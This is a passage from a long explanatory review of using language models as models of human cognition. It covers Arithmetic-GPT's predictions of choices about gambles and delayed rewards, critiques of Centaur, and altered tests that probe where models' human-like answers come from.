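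The controls are ablations, in which researchers remove or corrupt one part of the data to see what depends on it. In a "uniform" dataset, all probabilities and payoffs in the range were equally common. Each of the two datasets also had a corrupted version, which the preprint describes in two ways. In the main text, the answers have a 50% chance of showing the wrong sign, while a note to the results describes the answers as removed and the signs as random. The difference matters because a model trained on answers with only the sign scrambled could still learn to multiply.

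### From equations to predicted choices

The human data came from two datasets on gambles and two on delayed rewards. The gamble datasets were choices13k and the much smaller cpc18, which has 270 problems from a prediction competition. The delayed-reward datasets were gershman20, with 4,794 problems, and agrawal23, with 9,853. In the main analysis, the researchers left out gambles on which participants had received feedback, because learning from feedback would need a further explanation.

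They rewrote each problem as arithmetic, then fitted a regression on the trained model's embeddings, as Binz and Schulz had done with LLaMA's. For the gamble and the sure points, the inputs would be 0.8*4, 1*3 and the difference between them. Each input produces an embedding of 320 numbers, 960 in all. The regression used these numbers to predict the share of people who chose each option.

Arithmetic-GPT therefore starts from a problem that someone has already translated into the terms of a rational calculation. It has no access to the problem's original wording, and the ability to work from that wording is one of the main attractions of larger language models.

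For delayed rewards the translation also needs a discount factor. Zhu and colleagues fixed it at 0.85 a year and treated this as equivalent to 0.98 a month and 0.99 a day, but the daily rate is much steeper. A reward discounted at 0.99 a day would keep less than 3% of its value after a year, so delays written in days count for far more than the same delays written in years. The regression may correct for some of this, since the weight it gives each number is fitted to the human data.

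### Results on new problems

A regression with 960 predictors can fit noise as well as real patterns, so the most informative results come from cross-validation. The researchers fitted the regression on 90% of the problems in a dataset, tested it on the remaining 10%, and repeated this ten times with different random splits. They also used a penalty that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors, often to zero. The table gives the percentage of variance explained in the problems left out:

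| Source of the prediction | choices13k | cpc18 | gershman20 | agrawal23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 57.7 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 83.7 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform numbers | 56.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic but corrupted | 38.5 | 33.6 | 55.3 | 68.3 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform and corrupted | 38.5 | 21.9 | 51.1 | 54.0 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 33.1 | 23.5 | 15.3 | 50.4 |
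| Llama 3, problems as text | 54.0 | 35.0 | 52.7 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3, problems as equations | 38.6 | 20.8 | 54.9 | 87.6 |
| Network trained directly on human choices | 62.3 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 84.9 |

The top and bottom rows are the best evidence for the approach. On three of the datasets, embeddings from a model trained only on arithmetic did about as well as a network trained only on human choices. On choices13k, they fell short by less than five points.

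This also answers part of the worry about contamination. Arithmetic-GPT cannot have read about the experiments or learned to please raters, so a model can support predictions this good without having done either. Llama 3's resemblance to people may have a different source. When Zhu and colleagues asked Llama 3 to calculate expected values, it got even the whole-number part right only 21% of the time on uniform numbers and 39% on realistic ones, yet it beat Arithmetic-GPT on agrawal23 by six points. Skill at this kind of calculation is unlikely to explain why its embeddings are useful there.

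The advantage over Llama 3 is also less secure than it looks in the table. When Zhu and colleagues put the feedback trials back in, Llama 3's text embeddings explained 65.6% of the variance and Arithmetic-GPT's explained 64.3%, which puts the two models about level. That comparison had no held-out problems, so it is weaker evidence than the cross-validation. Still, the feedback trials matter, because researchers who use choices13k often keep only the problems with feedback. *A Random Rule Model* (2026), for instance, uses 9,831 of them because each has more repetitions, which gives a more precise estimate of how often people choose each option.

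### Correct sums matter more than realistic numbers

The controls suggest that the model's success came mainly from the arithmetic, although the preprint presents realistic frequencies as a key reason for it. With realistic numbers, corrupting the answers lowered scores by 19 points on choices13k, 18 on cpc18 and 15 on agrawal23. Changing from realistic to uniform numbers while keeping the answers correct lowered them by 1.3, 5.4 and 2.2 points. The 5.4-point drop on cpc18 is about the size of the standard error, so it could easily be chance.

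Neither change made much difference on gershman20. The model trained on corrupted but realistic equations explained 55.3%, nearly as much as the model trained on correct ones, while an untrained network explained only 15.3%. For these problems, the network evidently had to learn something about numbers, but not necessarily correct sums.

Zhu and colleagues describe the benefit of realistic numbers as small but consistent, and suggest that the human experiments may have covered too narrow a range to show a larger one. In the revised paper, they also trained models on nine combinations of probability and payoff distributions, with mixed results. On choices13k the realistic combination did best, but the worst of the nine was only 2.2 points behind. On agrawal23 the best result, 85.9%, came from payoffs concentrated on small amounts much more heavily than the bank data were. If matching the real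 world were what mattered, the real-world exponent should have given the best result there too.

Even the small benefit of realistic numbers may come only from better arithmetic. On uniform test equations, the model trained on realistic numbers gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the model trained on uniform numbers. The researchers suggest that realistic data help because similar numbers recur in them, which is known to help language models learn. In that case, realistic frequencies would improve the predictions by making the sums easier to learn, and the improvement would not mean that people's biases come from the numbers they meet in life.

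### Fewer equations and smaller networks

Zhu and colleagues concede that a person would not plausibly learn from a million random equations, so they retrained the model on smaller samples. With only 10,000 equations, it explained 57.7% of the variance on choices13k and 83.6% on agrawal23, almost the same as with a million.

This makes the data gap look much smaller, though the program went through the equations repeatedly. According to the preprint, it checked whether to stop only once every 100 passes. A person might work through 10,000 sums at school but is unlikely to repeat the same 10,000 a hundred times.

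Shrinking the network hurt performance more. With about 30,000 parameters and a million equations, the model explained 30.6% on choices13k and 56.8% on agrawal23. The researchers conclude that the model's capacity is critical to the quality of its embeddings. But the smaller network's embeddings also have 16 numbers instead of 320, so the regression had 48 predictors instead of 960. On choices13k, the small trained network did slightly worse than the large untrained one. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the drop came from worse arithmetic and how much from having fewer predictors. Fitting the large model's regression on only 48 predictors would help separate the two effects.

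### What the regression contributes

The untrained network's results are the most awkward in the table. Its weights are random and it can't add, but its embeddings still explained half the variance on agrawal23 and a third on choices13k.

An untrained network can help predict human choices because it still turns different equations into different lists of numbers. Some of those numbers will happen to rise with the size of a payoff or the length of a delay, and a regression fitted to thousands of human choices can find and weight them to match people's preferences. The fair measure of what arithmetic training adds is therefore the gap between the trained and untrained networks. That gap was 25 points on choices13k, 28 on cpc18, 42 on gershman20 and 33 on agrawal23. These gains are large, but smaller than the headline figures.

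Even this baseline is uncertain. When the researchers fitted and scored the regression on the same problems, the untrained network explained only 21.1% on agrawal23, less than half its cross-validated score. Cross-validation normally lowers a score, because it tests predictions on new problems. The two analyses fitted and scored the regression differently, which may account for some of the discrepancy.

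The regression also supplies a preference, which Arithmetic-GPT lacks. The pretrained model only calculates, and nothing in its training favours a sure 3 points over a gamble worth 3.2. Choosing by its answers would mean taking the gamble. The human-like choice appears only after the regression has been fitted to human choices to map embeddings to decisions, so the complete predictor relies on human choice data even though pretraining used none.

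This also limits the paper's claim that Arithmetic-GPT shows substantial transferability because it handles both gambles and delayed rewards, which otherwise need separate theories (prospect theory for gambles and hyperbolic discounting for delays). Although the pretrained network is the same in both cases, Zhu and colleagues fitted a new regression to each dataset. A stricter test would fit one regression to choices about gambles and use it unchanged to predict choices about delays. Two kinds of choice about money are still a narrow range compared with Llama's, a limitation the revised paper acknowledges.

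### Comparison with the psychological theories

Zhu and colleagues report that Arithmetic-GPT predicts people better than prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting do. That comparison used the same problems for fitting and scoring, which favours a regression with up to 960 adjustable numbers over theories with a handful. The paper gives no cross-validated scores for the two theories, but with so few parameters they would probably lose little on new problems. It is therefore reasonable to set their original scores beside both of Arithmetic-GPT's:

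| Percentage of variance explained | choices13k | cpc18 | gershman20 | agrawal23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, problems used for fitting | 70.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 95.5 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, new problems | 57.7 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 83.7 |
| Prospect theory, problems used for fitting | 51.5 | 54.2 | – | – |
| Hyperbolic discounting, problems used for fitting | – | – | 53.4 | 36.1 |

On choices13k the lead over prospect theory falls from 19 points to about 6, and on cpc18 it disappears. Overfitting is a particular danger with cpc18 because it has at most 270 problems. The network trained directly on human choices explained 97.8% of the variance on the cpc18 problems it was trained on, but 50.3% on new ones.

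With agrawal23 the lead is still very large, but hyperbolic discounting is a weak baseline there. The untrained network also beat it by 14 points on held-out problems. A one-parameter curve that does worse than random features must be missing something basic about how people answered those questions.

Prospect theory is not the best model of choices between gambles either. In the competition that preceded cpc18, no version of it reached the top ten, according to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) compared prospect theory and other classical models with BEAST, the specialised model that Binz and Schulz's regression on LLaMA only narrowly beat. BEAST predicted choices on the cpc18 gambles with known odds far better than any of the others. The Arithmetic-GPT paper does not include BEAST in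 its comparison, so although there is good evidence that arithmetic embeddings can compete with prospect theory, there is no direct evidence that they can compete with the best theory available.

### The curves inside the model

Prediction was only half of the aim. Zhu and colleagues also wanted to see whether the model had come to represent quantities in the distorted way that prospect theory describes. They took its embeddings for a range of probabilities, payoffs and discount factors, and compressed each set from 320 dimensions to one while preserving the distances between embeddings as well as possible. They then fitted the standard equations to the resulting curves:

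| Parameter | Arithmetic-GPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Probability weighting, γ | 0.58 | 0.61 for gains, 0.69 for losses |
| Curvature for gains, α | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Curvature for losses, β | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Loss aversion, λ | 1.4 | 2.25 |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k | 0.08 | usually 0.01 to 0.1 |

The human figures in the first four rows are Tversky and Kahneman's medians. The model's curves have the same general shape as the human ones in every case. Probabilities near 0.5 lie close together in the model, each extra unit of payoff adds less than the one before, and the curve is steeper for losses than for gains.

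Only some of the curves match people quantitatively, although Zhu and colleagues say that the curves do. Probability weighting is close, and k falls within the usual range, but the payoff curves bend much more than people's do. With α at 0.42, a prize of 100 is worth only 2.6 times as much as one of 10, whereas at 0.88 it is worth 7.6 times as much. Both curvature values are also below the range of 0.5 to 0.9 the paper gives as typical.

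How closely the model's loss aversion matches people's depends on which human estimate one uses. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. The model's 1.4 is well below that. It is close to the 1.31 from a smaller analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart in 2018, but that figure raises doubts about how loss-averse people are.

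Stewart and colleagues offer a simpler way to derive some of the same curves. In their theory, people have no internal scale for money or probability, but judge an amount by comparing it with a few others that come to mind. Its subjective value is its rank among them. Because small sums are common, going from £10 to £20 overtakes many remembered amounts, while going from £510 to £520 overtakes hardly any. When they ranked probability phrases by real-world frequency alone, without a neural network or expected values, they obtained a weighting curve with γ at 0.59, almost identical to Arithmetic-GPT's 0.58.

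Their theory attributes loss aversion to small losses being more common than small gains, since people receive a salary in one sum and spend it in many smaller ones. Arithmetic-GPT can't have learned loss aversion that way, because its gains and losses came from the same distribution. It is unclear why its curve is steeper for losses.

The ablations suggest that frequency alone does not explain the model's curves. Zhu and colleagues report that the model trained on realistic but corrupted equations had less human-like curves, even though the same probabilities and payoffs appeared equally often in its training data. The distortions in this network therefore seem to require both realistic numbers and correct answers.

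But the distortions can't account for much of the predictive accuracy. The model trained on uniform numbers also had less human-like curves, yet it predicted people's choices nearly as well. The regression uses all 960 numbers, so it can produce whatever distortion fits the human data, whether or not the model already has one.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that people depart from rational choice because they miscalculate. Arithmetic-GPT rarely miscalculates. After training on realistic numbers, it assigned an average probability of 0.98 to the correct answers to new equations of the same kind. A person who calculated that accurately and chose the option with the higher expected value would almost always choose rationally. To test the idea directly, researchers would need a model whose own wrong answers lead it to the choices people make, with no regression in between.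 The revised paper makes a weaker claim, that such models are suited to studying the problems people solve and do not directly describe how people solve them.

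## The case that predicting behaviour does not explain the mind

Some cognitive scientists think neither Centaur nor Arithmetic-GPT explains how people think, however well it predicts their choices. Much of their criticism is about Centaur, which its developers presented as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. The most direct replies are Bowers, Puebla and colleagues' *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) and Orr, Cranford and colleagues' *Not Even Wrong* (2025). Both groups praise the Psych-101 dataset but object to what Binz and colleagues concluded from the model they trained on it.

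### Remembering 256 digits

In a digit-span test, a person hears or sees a list of digits and repeats it. Most people manage about seven. Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur far longer lists, and it often reproduced 256 digits correctly. In a reaction-time task, Centaur gave accurate responses in 1 millisecond, or in any other time they asked for. Bowers described both tests in a comment on a post by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026).

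Both results follow from the way Centaur receives an experiment. In the digit-span transcripts that Binz and colleagues used, the list of digits appears just before the response. A participant has to remember the digits after they disappear, but a language model still has them in its input. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* makes the same point about language models in general. Their input stays available in the context window, the text that the network processes at once, so they largely avoid the limits that come from having to hold on to information. Centaur also handles response times as text. Some Psych-101 transcripts give them in milliseconds, and the model predicts them as it would any other number.

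Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, so the task was not new to Centaur. The model had learned to predict people's responses to lists of ordinary length without acquiring the memory limit that affects those responses.

Language models have superhuman memory on some tasks but do worse than people on others. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 language models with people on several memory tasks. In repeating nine digits in order, the models' accuracy was 75% and people's was 33%. In repeating three digits in reverse, the models' accuracy was 61% and people's was 96%. For people, reversing a list was only slightly harder than repeating it, but for the models it was much harder.

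Bowers and colleagues submitted their tests to *Nature*, which had published the Centaur paper. By Bowers's account, the editor declined them partly on the grounds that nobody should expect Centaur to match people in extreme situations. Bowers answered that a limited short-term memory is not an extreme requirement for a model of human short-term memory. The editor's reason also fits poorly with the Centaur paper's claim that the model can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in natural language, since a list of 256 digits is easy to express.

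A second journal, *eLife*, objected that the criticism rested on a result that different training might change. That is probably true, since someone could add long lists and human errors to the training data, and the next version might then make the same errors. But it would still have access to the whole list, so the new training would reproduce the effect of a limited memory without actually limiting the model's memory.

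### Why a good average score can hide such failures

Bowers and colleagues' first complaint is that nobody had tested Centaur severely. In Mayo's philosophy of statistics, a test is severe if it would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were, and data that agree with a claim are good evidence for it only if they come from such a test. In their main test, Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict the behaviour of new participants in familiar experiments. Those participants saw the same kinds of lists and gambles as those in the training data, so a model with unlimited memory could score well.

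Mayo illustrates the problem with an earlier experiment on vision. People and neural networks learned to sort objects into categories that depended on how the parts were arranged, for example which part was on top. Both did well on new objects. The researchers then kept the parts and changed the arrangement. People changed their answers, but the networks did not, because they had learned to recognise the parts. Testing more objects of the original kind would not have exposed this, since their parts and arrangement always went together.

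Binz and colleagues tested Centaur more than Bowers's comment acknowledges. They changed the cover story of one task, added a third option to another and tried about ten experiments outside Psych-101, and Centaur could have failed on any of them. But they scored most of these tests by overall fit. A severe test in Bowers's sense would change one factor that should affect behaviour according to a psychological theory, such as the length of a list, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as people's does. Other researchers have since removed parts of Centaur's prompts, and Liu and Ding (2025) argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that it is fundamentally limited in how it understands instructions.

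Bowers attributes the shortage of such tests to incentives. He says that reviewers and editors prefer studies that find similarities between networks and people, and that conferences three times rejected a toolkit for running psychological experiments on vision networks. He supports this work, so this is one side's account of how it was received.

### What a theory has to rule out

Orr and colleagues accuse Centaur's developers of a category error. A unified theory in Allen Newell's sense explains results from many tasks with one set of mental mechanisms. The best-known attempts are the cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R, programs with fixed kinds of memory and fixed learning rules that researchers use to model many tasks. Centaur also covers many tasks, but it does not specify any mental mechanisms that could be unified. Orr and colleagues therefore describe it as heading towards a unified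 model of behaviour without cognition.

Orr and colleagues add that a theory of cognition has to exclude some behaviour. No serious theory allows people to remember longer lists better than shorter ones, or memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes. Suppose someone invented transcripts of 60,000 participants who did both, and fine-tuned Llama on them. Orr and colleagues expect that the model would fit these transcripts well, as it would almost any data with some statistical regularity. If so, we can learn little about human minds from a fine-tuned Llama's success with real people.

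Binz and colleagues had a partial answer to this objection, since Centaur predicted human moves in economic games much better than those of an artificial agent. But Centaur was trained on human behaviour, and the objection concerns the training method. A copy of Llama fine-tuned on the artificial agent's moves might have predicted the agent better than it predicted people. Orr and colleagues did not train such a copy, so their claim rests on the known flexibility of these networks.

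They also compare Llama's 70 billion parameters with the 10 million choices in Psych-101, a ratio of 7,000 to 1. This ratio overstates how freely the model could be fitted to the choices, because Binz and colleagues adjusted only about 100 million parameters in fine-tuning, which is still about ten for every choice.

The title *Not Even Wrong*, a phrase from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, refers to the problem that bad predictions from Centaur would not refute any psychological idea. The fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the network's design or any of the 70 billion parameters. Prospect theory, by contrast, ranks a 50% chance of 20 points above a 50% chance of 10 whatever values its parameters take. If people reliably chose otherwise, the theory would be wrong, and a psychologist would know which assumption was wrong.

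Centaur's defenders can reply that prospect theory would also fail if every useful model had to begin with a mechanism. Tversky and Kahneman fitted its weighting function to people's choices without saying what mental process produces the curve. Psychologists still counted this as progress, and Stewart and colleagues later proposed a mechanism that would explain the curve. Centaur's defenders would find it harder to answer the demand that a model rule something out, because prospect theory does so and Centaur may not.

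### Newell's criteria

The Centaur preprint claimed that the model met nine of the twelve criteria for a theory of cognition that go back to Newell. Orr and colleagues went through the same list and accepted only three, one of them with a reservation:

| Criterion | Developers' verdict | Critics' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as an almost arbitrary function of the environment | Met | No |
| Operates in real time | Met | Unspecified |
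| Behaves rationally, that is, adapts effectively | Met | Unspecified |
| Uses vast knowledge | Met | Yes |
| Copes with error and the unexpected | Met | Yes, but hard to judge |
| Integrates diverse knowledge | Met | Maybe |
| Uses natural language | Met | Yes |
| Has a sense of self | Partly met | No |
| Learns from its environment | Met | Not in the usual sense |
| Acquires abilities through development | Not met | Unknown |
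| Arises through evolution | Not met | Unknown |
| Could be realised in a brain | Met | No |

Several of the disagreements come from the distinction between the process that produced Centaur, which learned a great deal, and the finished model, whose parameters stay fixed during an experiment. Orr and colleagues accept that new information can still enter through a longer input. A defender could say that this achieves much of what learning does, since Centaur's choices in a gambling task depend on the outcomes it has already received. But nothing carries over to the next session unless someone puts the old transcript back into the prompt, whereas a person who takes part in the same experiment twice usually starts the second session with some practice.

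Orr and colleagues object that Centaur does not specify how long any mental step, such as holding back a response, should take. Its speed depends on the hardware. Binz and colleagues did relate Centaur to response times, but only by using Hick's law, which is not part of the model.

Orr and colleagues were also surprised that none of the specialised models compared with Centaur was built in a cognitive architecture such as ACT-R, although they included prospect theory and several models of learning. Centaur was therefore not tested against the most serious attempts at a unified theory. That comparison would have taken a lot of work, because someone has to build an ACT-R model for each task. Orr and colleagues list removing the need for this work among Centaur's contributions.

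### Experiments that people never took

People took part in the original Psych-101 experiments, which often used pictures, sounds or time limits. Centaur processes text versions of those experiments, and Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given the text versions to people.

Their example is the Go/No-Go task, in which 463 participants made about 150,000 responses. Participants see one of two colours on a screen and must quickly press a button for one and do nothing for the other. The hard part is stopping a movement that has become automatic. The text version is a transcript that gives the colour as "colour1" or "colour2", the key pressed and the time in milliseconds, and someone reading it has no automatic movement to stop.

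If people behaved differently in the text version of an experiment than in the original, a model could match the original data while doing something unlike what the participants did. Orr and colleagues imagine giving people the same training as Centaur, but reading some 135,000 trials before the test is hardly practical, and it would ignore the experience of colours and buttons that people already have. A smaller study would be enough to start with. New participants would complete one session entirely in text, and researchers would compare their choices with the original ones. The results would probably vary by task, because a gamble described in words changes little when it moves from a screen to a transcript, while a test of inhibition changes almost completely.

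### The logic of the inference

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, published their analysis before Centaur existed. They collected statements from research that compares neural networks with brains and found a common form of argument behind them:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what humans do.
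2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, so the conclusion holds if both premises do. Guest and Martin object that researchers do not really believe the first premise. If they did, they would also have to accept its consequence, that a model which does not do what humans do cannot correlate with human data. Vision networks are a counterexample. They correlate with human classification of ordinary photographs, yet a change in the pixels too small for a person to see may lead a network to label a panda a gibbon. Researchers who see this usually say that the network needs better training or a different design. They do not conclude that the correlation was never there.

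A more believable premise is the converse, that a model will correlate with human data if it does what humans do. But inferring a shared process from the correlation is a mistake called affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street may have been washed by a street cleaner. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" when very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, as the decimal and binary cash registers did.

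Scientists rarely reason by strict deduction, and Guest and Martin say in a note that they do not recommend it for problems of induction. A good fit can still make a shared process more likely. How much more depends on how often a model with a different process would fit just as well:

P(shared | fit) = P(fit | shared) × P(shared) / P(fit)

Suppose a psychologist gives a 10% chance that a model works as people do, and expects such a model to fit well 95% of the time. If models that work differently would fit well 90% of the time, a good fit raises the psychologist's estimate only to about 10.5%. If they would fit well 5% of the time, the estimate rises to about 68%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the logical objection is connected to the demand for severe tests. A good fit is strong evidence that a model works as people do only when models that work differently would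 be unlikely to fit well. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so a good match was likely whatever process it used.

### Functionalism

Functionalism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960, holds that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not the material it is made of, so a machine could share our mental states. Some readers may therefore think it does not matter how a model works inside. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) think that Centaur's developers assume a crude form of functionalism. They call the resulting mistake the ascription fallacy, in which researchers explain a system's human-like output with the theory that explains such output in humans. Similarly, an aeroplane can fly, but that does not make it an explanation of how a bird flaps its wings.

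Putnam's view does not support the inference from fit either. Functionalists define a mental state's role partly by its relations to other mental states, as well as to inputs and outputs. Matching people's choices does not show that a model has the same inner relations. Da Pelo and colleagues therefore say that the assumption behind Centaur is closer to behaviourism, which considers only outward behaviour.

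They also accept that nobody can demand a perfect copy. As Norbert Wiener and a colleague joked in 1945, the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Da Pelo and colleagues therefore place models on a scale by asking how many of the mechanisms proposed by an accepted theory they contain. For the two-step task with the spaceships, they chose these requirements:

| Requirement | Weight | Centaur's score |
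|---|---|---|
| Updates its values after each piece of feedback | 1/3 | 0 |
| Combines the odds of each route with the value of its destination | 1/3 | 0 |
| Keeps information until the outcome arrives | 1/6 | 1 |
| Has a limited memory | 1/6 | 0 |

Centaur's structural score is therefore one sixth. This result depends heavily on how strictly one reads the requirements. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for combining routes and destinations because it has no explicit representation of the odds, although its choices can look as if it had one. A network could represent those odds in a form that nobody wrote into it, and only a study of its internal activity could settle whether Centaur does. Blake Richards, a computational neuroscientist, thought such studies of Centaur could be valuable, according to O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (*Science*,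 2025).

Their experiment is a more direct challenge. They gave five current language models information about how rewards work in the two-step task, drawn from 150 simulated rounds, but did not fine-tune them on human choices. The models then predicted 300 human decisions about as well as Centaur had, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If this result holds up, a model can fit human choices on this task well without being trained to imitate people.

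The measurement was rough, however. Da Pelo and colleagues could not read the models' probabilities directly, so they asked for each choice 150 times and counted the answers. They did this at a setting meant to make a model give its most likely answer every time, so the counts may not reflect how uncertain the model was. They call the comparison with Centaur descriptive, and it covers only one of 160 tasks.

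### Tide tables and the case for prediction

*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) compares fitted models to tide tables. People could predict the tides long before anyone explained them by the pull of the moon, and sailors still use tables that list the water level by date and hour. These tables predict the tide without explaining it. On this view, a language model that predicts what people will do is a very large table, compressed so that it can also fill in missing entries.

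Van Rooij and Guest have further reasons for opposing the replacement of theories with fitted models. Psychologists want to explain capacities, such as decision-making, and use tasks only as a way to study them. A model of one task, such as choosing between 3 sure points and a gamble, may be no help in explaining how someone decides whether to change careers. Van Rooij and Guest also fear that researchers who leave theory to machines will lose the skill of building theories. They want computer science to supply tools for that work instead. A psychologist would propose an explanation, often a wrong one, and then use formal analysis to find out what it could explain and whether a mind with limited time could carry out the process it describes.

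Van Rooij and Guest's broadest claim is that no AI trained on data can come close to human cognition in general. They base this on an earlier proof that the necessary learning is computationally intractable. Such proofs usually concern the hardest cases a method might face, and may reveal little about the cases that arise in practice. Van Rooij and Guest accept that AI may predict human performance on narrowly defined tasks. The argument about tide tables does not depend on the proof, since a table that was never wrong would still not explain the tides.

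Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*, take the opposite view, that prediction matters more than explanation when researchers apply machine learning to the mind. They argue that if a model's pattern of performance matches people's, under reasonable assumptions about how to compare them, researchers are justified in using the model to predict people. Each further task on which it succeeds adds confidence that it will succeed on the next.

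Centaur shows how this can go wrong. It predicted people's behaviour well on a familiar digit span test, but its results differed wildly from theirs when the lists were longer. Shah and Varma anticipate some of the trouble. They call the models opaque and say the difficulty of finding out why one fails to match people is a barrier to treating them as scientific theories. In practice, they and the critics disagree more about how much explanation should matter than about what a language model explains.

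*A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) traces this disagreement through the history of neural networks in psychology. James McClelland, one of the field's pioneers, wrote in 2009 that a good fit never shows that a model is the true explanation. He used models to explore what an idea would imply. In 2018 another researcher wrote that understanding a phenomenon means, above all, being able to predict all the variance in it that can be explained. Someone who accepts that definition will count Centaur's success at prediction as an explanation, so further prediction tests will not settle the disagreement.

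Prediction can still help a theorist who does not count it as explanation. On choices13k, the network trained directly on people's choices predicted choices on new problems better than prospect theory did on the problems used to fit it. This result does not identify what the theory is missing, but the gap shows that at least a tenth of the variation in people's choices is regular behaviour that the theory leaves out. Tide tables helped physicists in the same way, because a theory of the tides that contradicted them would have been wrong.

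### Models with controlled training data

Some of these objections apply only to general models such as Centaur. Arithmetic-GPT takes no instructions, so nobody can ask it to respond in a millisecond. Its failure would also have been easier to interpret. Zhu and colleagues proposed that learning to calculate produces useful representations of gambles and delays. If networks trained on corrupted sums had predicted people's choices equally well, as they nearly did on one of the four datasets, the result would have counted against that idea.

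Controlling the training data does less to make a model's memory humanlike. Oh and Linzen (2026) identify two ways in which language models outdo human readers. Models retain far more from training, and they retain the preceding text almost perfectly. A smaller training corpus addresses the first difference, but the second comes from the design of the network. A model trained on only as much language as a child receives would still have access to its whole input. Arithmetic-GPT can take in only 26 tokens, but all of them remain available throughout a calculation.

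The objection about text versions applies even more strongly to Arithmetic-GPT. Centaur receives instructions close to the ones participants read, but no participant in the gambling studies saw 0.8\*4-1\*3. Zhu and colleagues can reply that the translation is part of their hypothesis, since they propose that people do something like this calculation. But that hypothesis needs its own evidence, and a good fit to choices provides only a small part of that evidence.

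Guest and Martin's logical point applies to every model, whatever its training data. It is a somewhat weaker objection to Arithmetic-GPT, because the network's pretraining data contained no human choices, so a match with people was less assured. But the regression on top of the network was fitted to human choices, and it might have fitted the choices of very different creatures just as well. Researchers could check this by inventing participants who choose in ways no person does, such as preferring whichever payoff is an odd number, and fitting the same regression to their choices. If it predicted those choices as well as it predicts people's, the match with people would be weak evidence that the network resembles the human mind.

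## Can human-like behaviour be traced to its source when training data are undisclosed?

Zhu and colleagues can list every equation that Arithmetic-GPT learned from, but most of the language models that psychologists test have undisclosed training data. When one of these models answers a question as a person would, researchers have to infer, without seeing the data, which part of its training produced the answer.

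### Four explanations for one answer

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. An adult who is asked what this person thinks is in the bag will answer "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, also passed tests of this kind.

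A language model that correctly answers a question about a character's mistaken belief may have learned something general. Novels and news reports are full of people who act on mistaken beliefs, and a network that predicts such text well might learn to track what each character knows. But the training corpus may also have contained the same story and its answer, because researchers publish their test items. Or it may have contained people's answers to similar stories, which psychologists have discussed in print since the early 1980s. From those, a network could learn to answer with whatever is on the label when the label is misleading. Finally, the answer may come from post-training, if raters preferred it.

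All four explanations predict "chocolate", so that answer is not evidence for one over another. They could also all be partly true.

The same problem arises with the Linda question about the feminist bank teller, but the typical human answer to it is wrong. If raters reward correct answers during post-training, they would make a model's answers more human-like on the popcorn story and less human-like on the Linda question.

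### Altered tests

Researchers can separate the explanations by changing a test so that they predict different answers. Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and the label should no longer matter. GPT-3.5 still often answered as if the person believed the label. This counts against the idea that the model kept track of what people know, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned from this story or from others like it.

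Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, used the same method on moral judgement. They took 30 short scenarios on which earlier work had found close agreement between GPT-3.5 and people, and changed a few words in each to give it a very different meaning. For example, "Person X rescued an injured kitten from a tree" became "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". They then asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave four models the same instructions and some example ratings.

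| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, original wording | – | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with people, new wording | – | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Average change in rating after rewording | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6 on average, and a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the drop in correlation, because nearly 190 people rated each version and their averages are precise to about 0.2 points.

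The new wording changed Llama's and Centaur's ratings more than those of the OpenAI models, and Centaur's fine-tuning made almost no difference here. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise by similarity of wording, not meaning. That is too strong for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings did change, though often not as people's did. The experiment also can't show whether the original scenarios were in the models' training data. A model trained without them might still give too little weight to one odd word in a familiar kind of sentence.

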